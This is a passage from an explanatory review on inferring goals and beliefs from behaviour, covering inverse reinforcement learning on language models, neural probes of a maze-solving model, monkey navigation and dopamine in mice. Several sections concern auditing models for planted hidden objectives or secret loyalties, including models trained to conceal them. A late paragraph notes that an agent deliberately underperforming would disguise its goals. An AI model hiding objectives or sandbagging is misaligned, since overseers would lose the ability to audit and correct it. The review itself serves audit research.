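Auditors can ask a model questions and look inside it, whereas IRL uses only its behaviour. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or part of a word. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that the effects of actions are known exactly, because each new word is added to the text. This leaves only the reward unknown and removes one of the errors that Skalse and Abate found so damaging.

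In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to recover a planted objective. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They then tried to reconstruct the classifier's scores without using it. To do this, they compared non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the original model, and looked for a reward function that scored the non-toxic text higher by a clear margin. The reward function was a weighted sum of numbers from inside the original model.

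The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic test sentences with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the method can discover an unknown goal. The researchers had already sorted the examples by toxicity, so the method did not have to identify toxicity as the relevant feature. The recovered rewards also matched the human labels slightly better than the true reward did, so accuracy on those labels cannot measure how closely the recovered and true rewards agree.

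Retraining the original models with the recovered reward is a better test. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic text fell from 12.4 per cent to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent under the true reward. For the larger model, even the true reward lowered that probability only from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent, so there was little effect for the recovered reward to reproduce.

Joselowitz and colleagues also saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of the reward functions for the smaller model classified the sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because it offers several plausible interpretations. However, it leaves an auditor with the familiar problem of identifiability, because classification accuracy alone doesn't show which of these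 objectives the model has.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) responds by estimating a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. It adds comparisons in rounds and checks that the distribution narrows. Where the remaining candidates score a piece of text differently, the auditor knows not to trust the inferred reward. This is an honest way to report ambiguity, but a narrow distribution shows only that the data determine the weights, given the chosen features and the assumed model of choice. If either is wrong, the distribution can narrow around a wrong answer. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reduce the ambiguity by accounting for failures when fitting the reward, rather than treating all pairs of answers equally.

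Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, make the assumed model of choice explicit. Reward training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If π₀ is the original model and training finds the best possible compromise, the trained model π₁ gives answer y to question x with probability:

π₁(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/α) / Z(x)

R is the reward, α is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula has the same form as Yamaguchi and colleagues' model of a crawling worm, with the original language model in place of the worm's passive drift. Rearranging it gives:

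R(x,y) = α log[π₁(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + α log Z(x)

Suppose training triples the probability of a polite answer and cuts the probability of a rude answer to the same question to a third. The polite answer's reward must then exceed the rude answer's by α log 9, or about 2.2α. An analyst needs to know α to recover the scale of the rewards, and Z to compare the rewards of answers to different questions.

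The formula compares the model before and after one stage of training, so R would not capture an objective that the original model already had.

Computing Z would require summing over every possible answer. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by training a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set in which all the others come from the original model. The recovered rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones, and models retrained on them won between 48 and 52 per cent of comparisons with the originally trained models. Beigi and colleagues accept that the recovered reward may differ from the one used in training, and want it mainly to explain how training changed the model. The match is good for that purpose, but less reassuring for anyone worried about a rare, dangerous objective, because a correlation of 0.89 leaves about a fifth of the variation in reward unexplained.

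### Preferences with no answer key

Other researchers fit goals to language models without planting any. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted *utility functions*, which give each outcome a number for how strongly the model prefers it. In a simple version, the model chooses soft-optimally, with these utilities in place of action values.

Analysts can check such a fit for consistency, since no utility function can explain a model's choices if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They can also check whether the fit predicts choices they held back. A model could still pass both checks by consistently giving answers that people are likely to approve of. In the toxicity studies, researchers could compare their results with the true reward, and Sadeghi and colleagues could compare theirs with the instructions they had given, but analysts have no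 equivalent for preferences that nobody planted.

Researchers could supply the missing calibration without much difficulty by running the same forced choices on a model with a known secret loyalty and checking whether the loyalty appears in its fitted utilities. They could also test models trained to conceal the loyalty. If the utilities missed a loyalty that affected the model's behaviour elsewhere, consistent choices from an ordinary model would be weak evidence about what it will do.

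### Does success on planted objectives carry over?

Using planted objectives to judge audits of ordinary models requires much the same extrapolation as going from the instructed students to the monkeys. In both cases, the method is tested on clear goals that someone deliberately supplied, then applied to goals that arose from a long process of training and may be less distinct.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They planted each behaviour with a short, narrow round of extra training, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity. A behaviour that developed throughout training might be more widely spread and harder to find.

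Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the way a quirk is planted affects how easily it can be detected. They trained 61 small language models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. Within each group, they tried to match how often the models showed the quirk, so that differences in detection would not simply reflect its strength. Methods for detecting the quirk from internal activity still worked far better on some models than on others. The training method that made detection easiest also varied from quirk to quirk.

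Szablewski and colleagues also built the quirk into the ordinary training data for one stage of a model's development, which is closer to how an unwanted trait would arise by accident. These models were often among the hardest to interpret. Another set of models learned a quirk only by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. One technique, which uses a language model to describe another model's activity in words, identified the quirk in the imitators with 16.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 41.1 per cent in the other trained models. They suggest that the unnatural style of the usual training texts leaves extra traces, which an imitator does not inherit.

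Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model and that the damage can hide what was planted, so planted goals are not always easier to find than natural ones. They examined 80 models that another group had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes or no, for example about whether to buy a car. The training had left some models so prone to one-word answers that they could no longer explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method, and one common interpretability tool improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

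Success on a planted objective may therefore overstate how well a method works on ordinary models, and failure may understate it. The size of the error also depends on the method. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models made in several ways, with the behaviour equally strong in each. A method that works on all of them deserves more trust than one that has a high average score but fails on some, though none of these models is guaranteed to resemble a naturally trained one.

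Researchers can also trace the causes of some unplanned behaviours. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool indicated that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. This behaviour is much simpler than a hidden goal, but it arose in ordinary training, and the researchers could still check the tool's explanation against the data.

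## Monkeys and a language model seeking a target: separating goals from beliefs

The players in Sadeghi and colleagues' balancing task could always see the cursor, so a player who let it drift probably did not mind where it was. The same inference is riskier when the target is hidden, because an animal that stops short may want to save effort or may believe it has arrived.

Suppose a monkey steers through a virtual landscape towards a spot it saw briefly, and gets juice if it stops within 0.6 m of that spot. One monkey thinks it is moving 15 per cent faster than it is, so it stops after 87 per cent of the distance, which is 0.87 m for a target 1 m away and 3.48 m for a target 4 m away. Another monkey knows exactly where it is but stops as soon as it is close enough for the juice, which is after 0.4 m and 3.4 m for the same targets.

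The two monkeys behave almost identically on the far target, so telling them apart requires testing a range of distances. The mistaken monkey falls further short on more distant targets, while the other always stops 0.6 m early. But a monkey that finds long journeys tiring might also fall further short on distant targets, so this test would not distinguish it from the mistaken one. Leaving the target visible would, because the mistaken monkey would then stop in the right place while the tired one would still stop early.

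### Assuming that the agent is rational but mistaken

Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes the agent's knowledge of the world as given and estimates its rewards, while *inverse rational control* estimates both. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) assume that an agent chooses the best actions according to its own understanding of the task, which may be wrong. They call such an agent rational but not necessarily optimal.

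*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to smooth movement. It distinguishes the true settings of the task, φ, from the agent's own settings, θ. For the steering monkey, φ includes how fast the joystick really moves it. θ includes how fast the monkey thinks the joystick moves it, how unreliable it thinks its eyesight is, and how much it values juice compared with effort. The experimenter knows φ and has to infer θ.

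The modelled monkey keeps a *belief*, which gives a probability to each place it might be, and updates it at every step:

B(sₜ) ∝ O(oₜ|sₜ) Σₛ T(sₜ|s,aₜ₋₁) B(s)

T is the probability that the monkey's last action, aₜ₋₁, took it from state s to state sₜ. The sum therefore predicts where the monkey is now. O is the probability of seeing oₜ from there, and it corrects the prediction. The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. (For continuous positions, an integral replaces the sum.)

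For example, the monkey may expect its push on the joystick to carry it at 2 m per second, while the ground seems to move past at 1.6 m per second. If it trusts both sources equally, it estimates its speed at 1.8 m per second. If it trusts its eyes three times as much as its expectation, it estimates 1.7 m per second. After two seconds, the two estimates of distance travelled would differ by 20 cm.

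The experimenter cannot know exactly what the monkey perceived, because noise in the monkey's nervous system distorts it. The computer therefore starts with a guess at θ, draws many possible series of observations, and works out the beliefs that each series would have produced. It then looks for the θ that maximises:

Σₗ Σₜ [log O(oₜˡ|sₜ;θ) + log π(aₜ|bₜˡ;θ)]

Here l indexes the imagined series, and b is the belief. The first term measures how plausible the imagined observations are, given where the monkey really was. The second measures how probable the recorded actions are, as in ordinary IRL, except that the policy π depends on the monkey's belief rather than the true state. The computer then uses the improved θ to draw new observations and repeats the process.

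Finding the best policy from scratch for every candidate θ would take far too long. Kwon and colleagues trained one pair of neural networks on the whole family of tasks, with θ as an extra input, so that the same networks could supply a policy for any θ. In *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021), Xaq Pitkow, who helped to develop the method, describes it as a search through artificial agents that are each optimal for a different world. The experimenter gives them all the animal's task and finds the one that behaves most like the animal.

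Kwon and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents. From 500 trials of roughly 5 to 15 steps each, the method recovered settings close to the true ones. A monkey can easily complete that many trials. Like the simulated worms, though, these agents followed the assumed model exactly, and real monkeys may not.

### Monkeys catching fireflies

Researchers call the steering task "catching fireflies" because the target blinks and disappears. In *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex* (2023), Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues had three monkeys do it. The target appeared for 0.3 seconds at a random place 1 to 4 m away. The ground had a texture that gave a sense of movement (*optic flow*), but each piece of it vanished too quickly to serve as a landmark, so the monkeys had to keep track of the target's position by adding up their own movements.

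The monkeys earned juice on 61.5 per cent of trials and stopped an average of 0.41 m from the target. They travelled about 0.87 m further for each extra metre of target distance. They fell clearly short only on the most distant targets, which Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues attribute to growing uncertainty about position.

The target stayed visible on a random tenth of trials. The researchers scored accuracy from 0.5 (stopping places unrelated to the target) to 1 (perfect stops). The monkeys scored 0.94 when they could see the target and 0.88 when they could not, so keeping it in view halved their gap to a perfect score. Because the reward was the same on both kinds of trial, a good part of their error came from not knowing where the target was.

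Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, fitted inverse rational control to monkeys doing this task. In the best-fitting model, the monkey changed how much it relied on its eyes when the joystick behaved unexpectedly, and it valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. The method therefore attributed the first effect to the monkey's beliefs and the second to its rewards. This separation depends on modelling the monkey's uncertainty accurately. A monkey that was unusually unsure of its position after turning might also make less effort to reach targets at the side, and a model that understated this uncertainty would attribute the reduced effort to a lower reward.

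A study of people shows that the two kinds of estimate can be closely linked. In *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder*, Chen, Noel and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to people with and without autism. The groups performed similarly overall but took different paths. In the fitted models, the difference came partly from how autistic participants weighed what they saw and partly from their lower subjective cost of moving the joystick.

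The numbers come from a shorter paper on the task by Chen, Noel and colleagues, *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, which covers 14 autistic participants and 25 others. On each setting, the groups differed by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. The researchers could tell the groups apart better by considering all the settings together, because errors in one estimate tend to go with errors in another. But with around ten settings and 39 people, a classifier can partly separate even arbitrary groups, so the result needs checking on new participants.

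### Looking for the belief in the brain

A fitted belief changes from moment to moment, so researchers can look for matching changes in brain recordings. Pitkow told Medical Xpress (2020) that if the modelled thoughts and the brain's representation of them change in parallel, the model has probably captured part of the brain's computation.

Wu and colleagues tried this on an artificial neural network. According to Pitkow's summary of the work, they trained the network on a foraging task, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, and then found the network activity that encoded those beliefs. This is a useful test, but it does not show that the fitted beliefs exist in an animal.

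Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues provide evidence from real monkeys, though they did not directly test inverse rational control. They recorded from area 7a, a region towards the back of the brain that receives information about motion. Their main analysis used 244 neurons, of which 37 per cent responded to the distance or direction of the hidden target. They trained a decoder to estimate the target's position from the neurons' combined activity, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true position.

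The decoder's mistakes matter most here because, if the activity reflects what the monkey believes, the decoder should err in the same direction as the monkey. The decoder typically placed the target 13 cm too close on trials where the monkeys stopped too early, and 11 cm too far away on trials where they went too far. The decoder's error alone distinguished early stops from late ones with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

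This favours mistaken belief over indifference as an explanation of many of the misses. If a monkey knew it was short of the target and did not care, its brain activity should have reflected the correct distance. The evidence is not decisive, because 58 per cent of the neurons also carried signals about hand movement. A monkey about to stop early moves its hand like a monkey close to the target, and the decoder could have partly relied on that movement. Signals that drift slowly can also correlate by chance, which is a recurring problem in research on reward and the brain. A sharper test would train one decoder on the true distance and another on the monkey's believed distance, as estimated by inverse rational control, and see which the neurons track better.

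Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues also changed the task for two of the monkeys by altering the joystick's sensitivity, thinning out the ground texture, or pushing the monkey off course during a journey. Accuracy fell only from 0.88 to 0.84, so the monkeys were not simply holding the joystick for a memorised time. The neurons' responses to the hidden target changed considerably, especially after the joystick changes and the pushes, while their responses to visible motion and hand movement stayed fairly stable.

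Changes like these help separate goals from beliefs because they affect what the monkey can know but not the reward. *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity* describes an extreme version in which experimenters cut the optic flow 50-fold, so the monkeys had to rely heavily on what they had learned about the joystick. If the inferred reward for juice changed along with the texture of the ground, the fit would be wrongly treating a change in belief as a change in reward.

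### When saving thought looks like a false belief

Inverse rational control assumes that an animal reasons perfectly from its beliefs, rewards and costs, so it has to use these to explain every oddity in the animal's behaviour. This is one way to stop an analyst from explaining the same behaviour by a different goal combined with a reasoning error, but if the animal does make a reasoning error, it distorts the estimates of the animal's beliefs, rewards or costs.

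In *Frugal inference for control*, Olivos-Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow (2025) study agents that incur a penalty for every bit of information in their beliefs, as a drone with a small battery might. When the penalty is small or errors are serious, the agent does best to reason perfectly. Above a certain penalty, it does better to leave some uncertainty unresolved, and more than one way of doing this is equally good. A credulous agent overreacts to each new observation and keeps correcting itself, while a sceptical agent largely ignores new observations and corrects itself slowly. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, both strategies kept the pole up equally well and incurred the same penalty.

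Olivos-Castillo and colleagues gave both agents full knowledge of how their world works, but each strategy also looks exactly like perfect reasoning from a mistaken model of that world. The credulous agent appears to believe that the world is full of random disturbances, and the sceptical agent appears to believe that the world is unstable but has few disturbances. Someone using inverse rational control could therefore infer two different false beliefs in agents that were only reducing their computation.

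The distinction between goals and beliefs hardly matters for predicting an agent's behaviour in the same task, but it matters to anyone who wants to correct the agent, because giving it information it already has would not help.

### A language model with a map

Arghal and colleagues investigated a related question about a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a freely available OpenAI model, to move through mazes to a goal square in as few steps as possible. Before each step, the model received the whole maze as a grid of text symbols.

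Unlike the monkeys, the model could see its target. Arghal and colleagues had first tried mazes in which most squares were covered until the model came near them. The model retraced its steps needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked and went towards known dead ends. The researchers could infer little about a model's goals from failures like these, so they switched to fully visible mazes.

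They built 300 mazes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with walls ranging from none to so many that only one route connected any two squares. In the smallest mazes, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 78.7 per cent in the largest and 66.6 per cent in the mazes with the most walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not simply drawn to one corner, as Langosco and colleagues' maze agent was.

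The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. In this condition, 75 per cent of the model's wasteful moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time.

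Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games. It could have a small, separate goal of getting the key, or it could mistakenly believe that the key might be needed. The second explanation is quite plausible because the instructions described how keys open doors even when the maze had no door. Telling the model that the key does nothing would help to separate the two explanations, since a model that only misunderstood should then leave the key alone.

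### Decoding the model's map

Even with the whole maze visible, the model could misread the grid and make a wrong move because of a wrong belief. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to reason about its move. They then trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to decode the maze from that activity. The probe took the activity and a square's coordinates and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal or a wall, or was open. They ran the probe on every square to build a decoded map.

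The probe labelled around 70 per cent of the squares correctly, and 75.7 per cent in 11 by 11 mazes. It usually found the goal but also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal, and it often missed walls. Its single best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average.

A simpler probe that could only take weighted sums of the activity scored 39.1 per cent on the 11-by-11 mazes. This leaves some doubt about whether the model itself forms a map, because a flexible probe can build one from scattered information that the model never combines.

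Arghal and colleagues then found that, on average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map were true. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from a poor representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

There is reason to treat this figure cautiously. Of all the model's moves, 82.5 per cent were right on the decoded map and about 87 per cent were right on the true map. If the model were acting on the decoded map, one would expect its moves to fit that map better than the true one.

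The reported percentages imply that about 21 of every 100 moves in the largest mazes were wrong on the true map. The decoded map explains about 13 of these, because they were correct on that map, but about 13 other moves were correct on the true map and wrong on the decoded one. Of every 100 moves in the smallest mazes, the decoded map explains about one wrong move and makes about eight correct moves wrong.

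Some of the agreement between the wrong moves and the decoded map may be due to chance. In an open maze, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being right on any inaccurate map. Consistent with this, the share of wrong moves that the decoded map explained was highest in mazes with few walls (88.4 per cent) and lowest in those with the most (37.4 per cent). Comparing each move with a map decoded from a different maze would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

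Arghal and colleagues attribute the poorer overall fit to reducing a blurred map to one location for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate locations, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the true map did. However, allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as correct, which accounts for part of the improvement.

The researchers also tried to change the map inside the model using *activation patching*, which means copying internal activity from one run into another to see whether the behaviour changes too. They made pairs of 7-by-7 mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once at certain positions in the text did change it, but copying everything the model has computed about a maze is close to giving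 it the other maze.

The failure means that researchers can decode the map but have not shown that the model uses it. The map could still be relevant, since the model may store the same information in many layers. Mini and colleagues had stronger evidence for their much smaller maze network, which they could often redirect by changing a single value.

Even a perfect decoded map would mainly show what the model believed. The probe learned to locate the square marked as the goal, but a model trying to avoid that square would also need information about its location. We need both the map and the model's moves to show that it was trying to reach the square. Poor planning could also explain a bad route, even if the model had the right goal and accurate beliefs.

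### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

Arghal and colleagues' study is part of a wider effort to measure how strongly an agent pursues a goal. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an agent as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming that it is optimising that function. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) quote and criticise this definition in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

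The thirsty mouse at the junction shows how such a score could work. Predicting each turn by coin toss leaves one bit of uncertainty. If the mouse turns right 85 per cent of the time, a model of a water-seeking mouse that predicts this leaves 0.61 bits, so the hypothesis that the mouse seeks water scores 0.39 bits per turn. The score would be one bit for a mouse that always turned right and zero for one that turned at random.

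An unskilled agent scores low on this measure even if it is strongly motivated to reach its goal. Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to correct for this by measuring the agent's abilities separately. Suppose a language model succeeds at each of two steps 90 per cent of the time when tested on them separately. If it used its abilities fully, it should complete both steps 81 per cent of the time. If it completes both only 50 per cent of the time, the shortfall could come from a lack of motivation or from difficulty in combining the steps.

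Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their technical objections is that in a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a wandering mouse is as good a cheese-seeker as any other. MacDermott and colleagues' measure deals with most such cases by giving a score of zero to any goal that the agent cannot affect.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a score for "wanting cheese" depends on which of these goals the analyst specified. The problem gets harder with more than one agent. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, the second may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To interpret the move, the first mouse has to model what the second wants and believes, including what it believes about the first,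 and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, and it applies to every fitted goal in this field. But some descriptions are still better than others. Replacing the cheese with another food would test whether the mouse wants cheese in particular or just food, and the mouse's response does not depend on how anyone defines a goal. A score is more useful for comparing specific alternatives like these than for saying in general that one agent is more goal-directed than another.

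Evidence from inside a system also depends on definitions, because researchers must give a probe labelled examples of what it should detect. Such evidence can still show that an agent had the information it needed, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation for missing the target.

### Capable agents must have learned how the world works

The methods described so far estimate an agent's knowledge along with its goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of tasks, its behaviour alone reveals what it has learned about its environment. They define a *world model* as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

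The proof uses an agent that takes instructions. The analyst offers it two incompatible goals, and its first action shows which one it is pursuing. For example, suppose a door opens on some fraction of pushes. The analyst asks the agent to push 100 times and aim for either at most 30 openings or more than 30. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. The analyst then repeats the request with thresholds other than 30, and the threshold at which the agent switches goals shows roughly how often the door opens.

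Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. Let n be the largest number of successive steps in the goals that the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, meaning that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a door that opens half the time, the estimate from an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is within about 7.5 percentage points of the true probability. With n = 1,001, it is within 2.4 points. The longer the tasks an agent can carry out, the more accurately it must have learned how its environment works. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned this, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could extract a world model from its choices.

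They tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result applies only to environments that the agent can fully observe, so it does not cover the monkeys' hidden target. It shows that the agent's policy contains information about how the environment works, but not that the agent consults a model when it plans. The recovered model also describes the real environment, not the agent's false beliefs about it. To recover the agent's own beliefs, the analyst has to assume that its actions are nearly optimal under its own model, which is close to the assumption behind inverse rational control.

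Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem completes a set of three problems, each of which uses two of the policy, the goal and the world model to find the third. Planning finds the policy, IRL finds the goal, and their method finds the world model. An analyst who has only the policy therefore cannot expect to recover both the goal and the world model without further assumptions.

If an AI agent follows instructions, developers may be able to separate its goals from its beliefs. They could assign it many different goals, use its choices to work out what it knows about its environment, and then hold that knowledge fixed while inferring what it pursues when nobody has given it a goal. This would fail if the agent deliberately did badly on the assigned tasks, because its mistakes would then look like ignorance.

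## Dopamine and value neurons: checking inferred rewards against brain recordings

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues could compare their monkeys' brain activity with the true position of the hidden target. But nobody knows a mouse's true reward function, so checking a fitted one against the brain requires a brain signal that reliably tracks reward. The usual candidate is dopamine, a chemical that some neurons deep in the brain release into other regions, including the striatum, which helps to select actions.

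### What dopamine might signal

On the most widely held account, dopamine signals a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the outcome an animal gets and the outcome it expected. In the notation used for the mouse at the junction, the error on a move from s to s′ is:

δ = r(s,a) + βV(s′) − V(s)

Unexpected water produces a positive error. Once a tone reliably predicts the water, the tone produces the error and the water produces almost none. If the water then doesn't arrive, the error is negative. The animal uses these errors to correct its values. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* cites evidence for this account from dopamine recordings and from experiments that manipulate dopamine neurons with light.

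Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose instead that dopamine carries information about what causes what. In this *retrospective* model, the animal looks back from a reward to what preceded it, whereas in the prediction-error account it looks forward from a cue. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, which supports the retrospective view. Over a fixed period, the mice learned as much from a few pairings of cue and reward as from many. In the usual models, more pairings should produce more learning.

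The dispute continues. Qian and colleagues weakened the link between a cue and its reward by giving mice extra rewards. Extra rewards that came without warning weakened the link more than those that followed a different cue, which the team took as evidence for forward-looking predictions. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) counters that the mice may have treated the two cues as partly interchangeable, in which case a reward after either cue would help preserve the original link.

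A third possibility is that dopamine controls how much an animal learns from a moment, without indicating whether the moment went well or badly. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) studied thirsty mice that heard a tone shortly before receiving sweetened water. The size of a mouse's dopamine response to water in the first 100 trials predicted how quickly the mouse would collect the water hundreds of trials later, but not how strongly its dopamine would respond to the tone. Simulated agents learned the task significantly less well when the dopamine-like signal carried the error than when it set the rate of learning. These agents adjusted their actions directly and never estimated how much reward to expect.

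The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates *wanting* a reward from *liking* it, and argues that dopamine drives the wanting. On his account, dopamine could show what attracts an animal without showing what it enjoys.

### What a match with dopamine would prove

Whether a dopamine recording can confirm a fitted reward depends on which of these accounts is correct. In the two-place world, for example, two reward tables fitted the animal's behaviour equally well. Table 1 gave 1 for going from A to B and 1 for staying at B, while table 2 gave 2 for going from A to B, 0 for staying at B and −2 for leaving B.

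If dopamine carried the reward, a perfect recording would show which table is right, because the signal on entering B would be twice as large under table 2. But if it carries the prediction error, the recording can't distinguish the tables, because the error is the same under both. With a discount factor of 0.5, the error on going from A to B is 1 + 0.5 × 2.63 − 2.63 = −0.31 under table 1, and 2 + 0.5 × 0.63 − 2.63 = −0.31 under table 2. It is slightly negative because the smoothed value V is a little higher than the value of the best action. The errors on the other three moves also agree, because potential shaping changes the rewards and the values together in a way that cancels out in the prediction error.

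The number −0.31 is also the logarithm of 0.73, the probability that the animal goes to B. Once a soft-optimal animal has learned a world without chance events, its prediction error on each move equals the logarithm of the probability of that move. Even a perfect recording of these errors would then add no information to a record of the animal's choices.

If Coddington and colleagues are right, a match between dopamine and a fitted reward would be even harder to interpret, because dopamine would be high whenever there was a lot to learn. A researcher who treats a correlation with dopamine as support for a fitted reward therefore assumes that dopamine acts as the reward, or at least rises and falls with it.

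### Dopamine in an empty arena

In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (2023), Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues recorded dopamine in mice that had no reward to seek. The mice spent half an hour at a time in a dark, empty arena. Software divided their movements into 37 common *syllables*, such as a turn, a rear or a pause, which typically lasted about 0.4 seconds. In 14 mice, a fluorescent sensor showed the level of dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region that helps put natural movements in sequence.

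Dopamine rose briefly during nearly every syllable. On a standardised scale, the average rise was 2.12, compared with 2.36 when mice began to eat a piece of chocolate, though the chocolate figure comes from only ten rises. After a large rise during a syllable, the mouse used that syllable more over the next few minutes, and its choices over the next few seconds were less predictable. The size of a rise did not indicate which syllable the mouse was performing.

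To test whether dopamine caused these changes, Markowitz and colleagues used 20 mice whose dopamine neurons responded to light. A computer recognised a chosen syllable as it happened and, three times out of four, triggered a quarter-second flash. The researchers had set the flash's strength to release about as much dopamine as a natural rise. They did this with six different syllables in each mouse.

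The mice used the chosen syllables more, and kept doing so after the stimulation ended. Other syllables did not become more common. The light did not start or alter the movement, and the mice did not come to prefer the part of the arena where they had received it. When the researchers triggered the light only during fast versions of a syllable, later versions became faster. Only 9 of the 20 mice learned clearly, meaning their average gain was larger than any of the 12 control mice's. The best learners tended to be those whose natural dopamine rises were most strongly linked to later behaviour.

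This is strong evidence that dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum reinforces movements, but weaker evidence about goals. A mouse that turns more often because dopamine accompanied its earlier turns may have formed a habit, without wanting anything that turning brings. Markowitz and colleagues also trained a simulated agent with the recorded dopamine as its reward, and its choices of the next syllable came to resemble those of real mice. They suggest that mice act as if to maximise dopamine, but add that their data could also be consistent with a model in which dopamine is a prediction error. They say the mice responded to the light too quickly to distinguish the two explanations.

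Researchers could also use the light as a planted objective for animals. If they fitted a reward function to the stimulation sessions, the inferred reward for the chosen syllable should rise in the mice that learned and stay the same in the controls.

### Rewards fitted without the dopamine

Two later studies fitted reward functions to the syllables alone and then compared the results with the dopamine recordings. In both, the state is the current syllable and the action is choosing the next one.

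Ke and colleagues used SWIRL, their method with hidden modes, on 159 sequences of 300 syllables, keeping only the nine most common syllables. They settled on five modes. Two of these strongly rewarded pausing and became more common towards the end of a session, which matches the mice slowing down. In two other modes, the fitted rewards had correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 with average dopamine levels, so they accounted for 16 and 23 per cent of the variation in dopamine. Ke and colleagues single out these two modes for their relatively high correlations, so these figures overstate how well the fitted rewards match dopamine in general.

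Letting rewards depend on earlier states made SWIRL's predictions worse, unlike in the labyrinth. Ke and colleagues think this is because they had merged repeated syllables and dropped rare ones, so the steps could vary widely in duration.

Dopamine varies even when a mouse repeats the same transition between syllables, so Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each transition a probability distribution over rewards. Ordinary IRL gives it a single number. Bayesian IRL also produces a distribution, but that distribution describes the analyst's uncertainty about a fixed reward.

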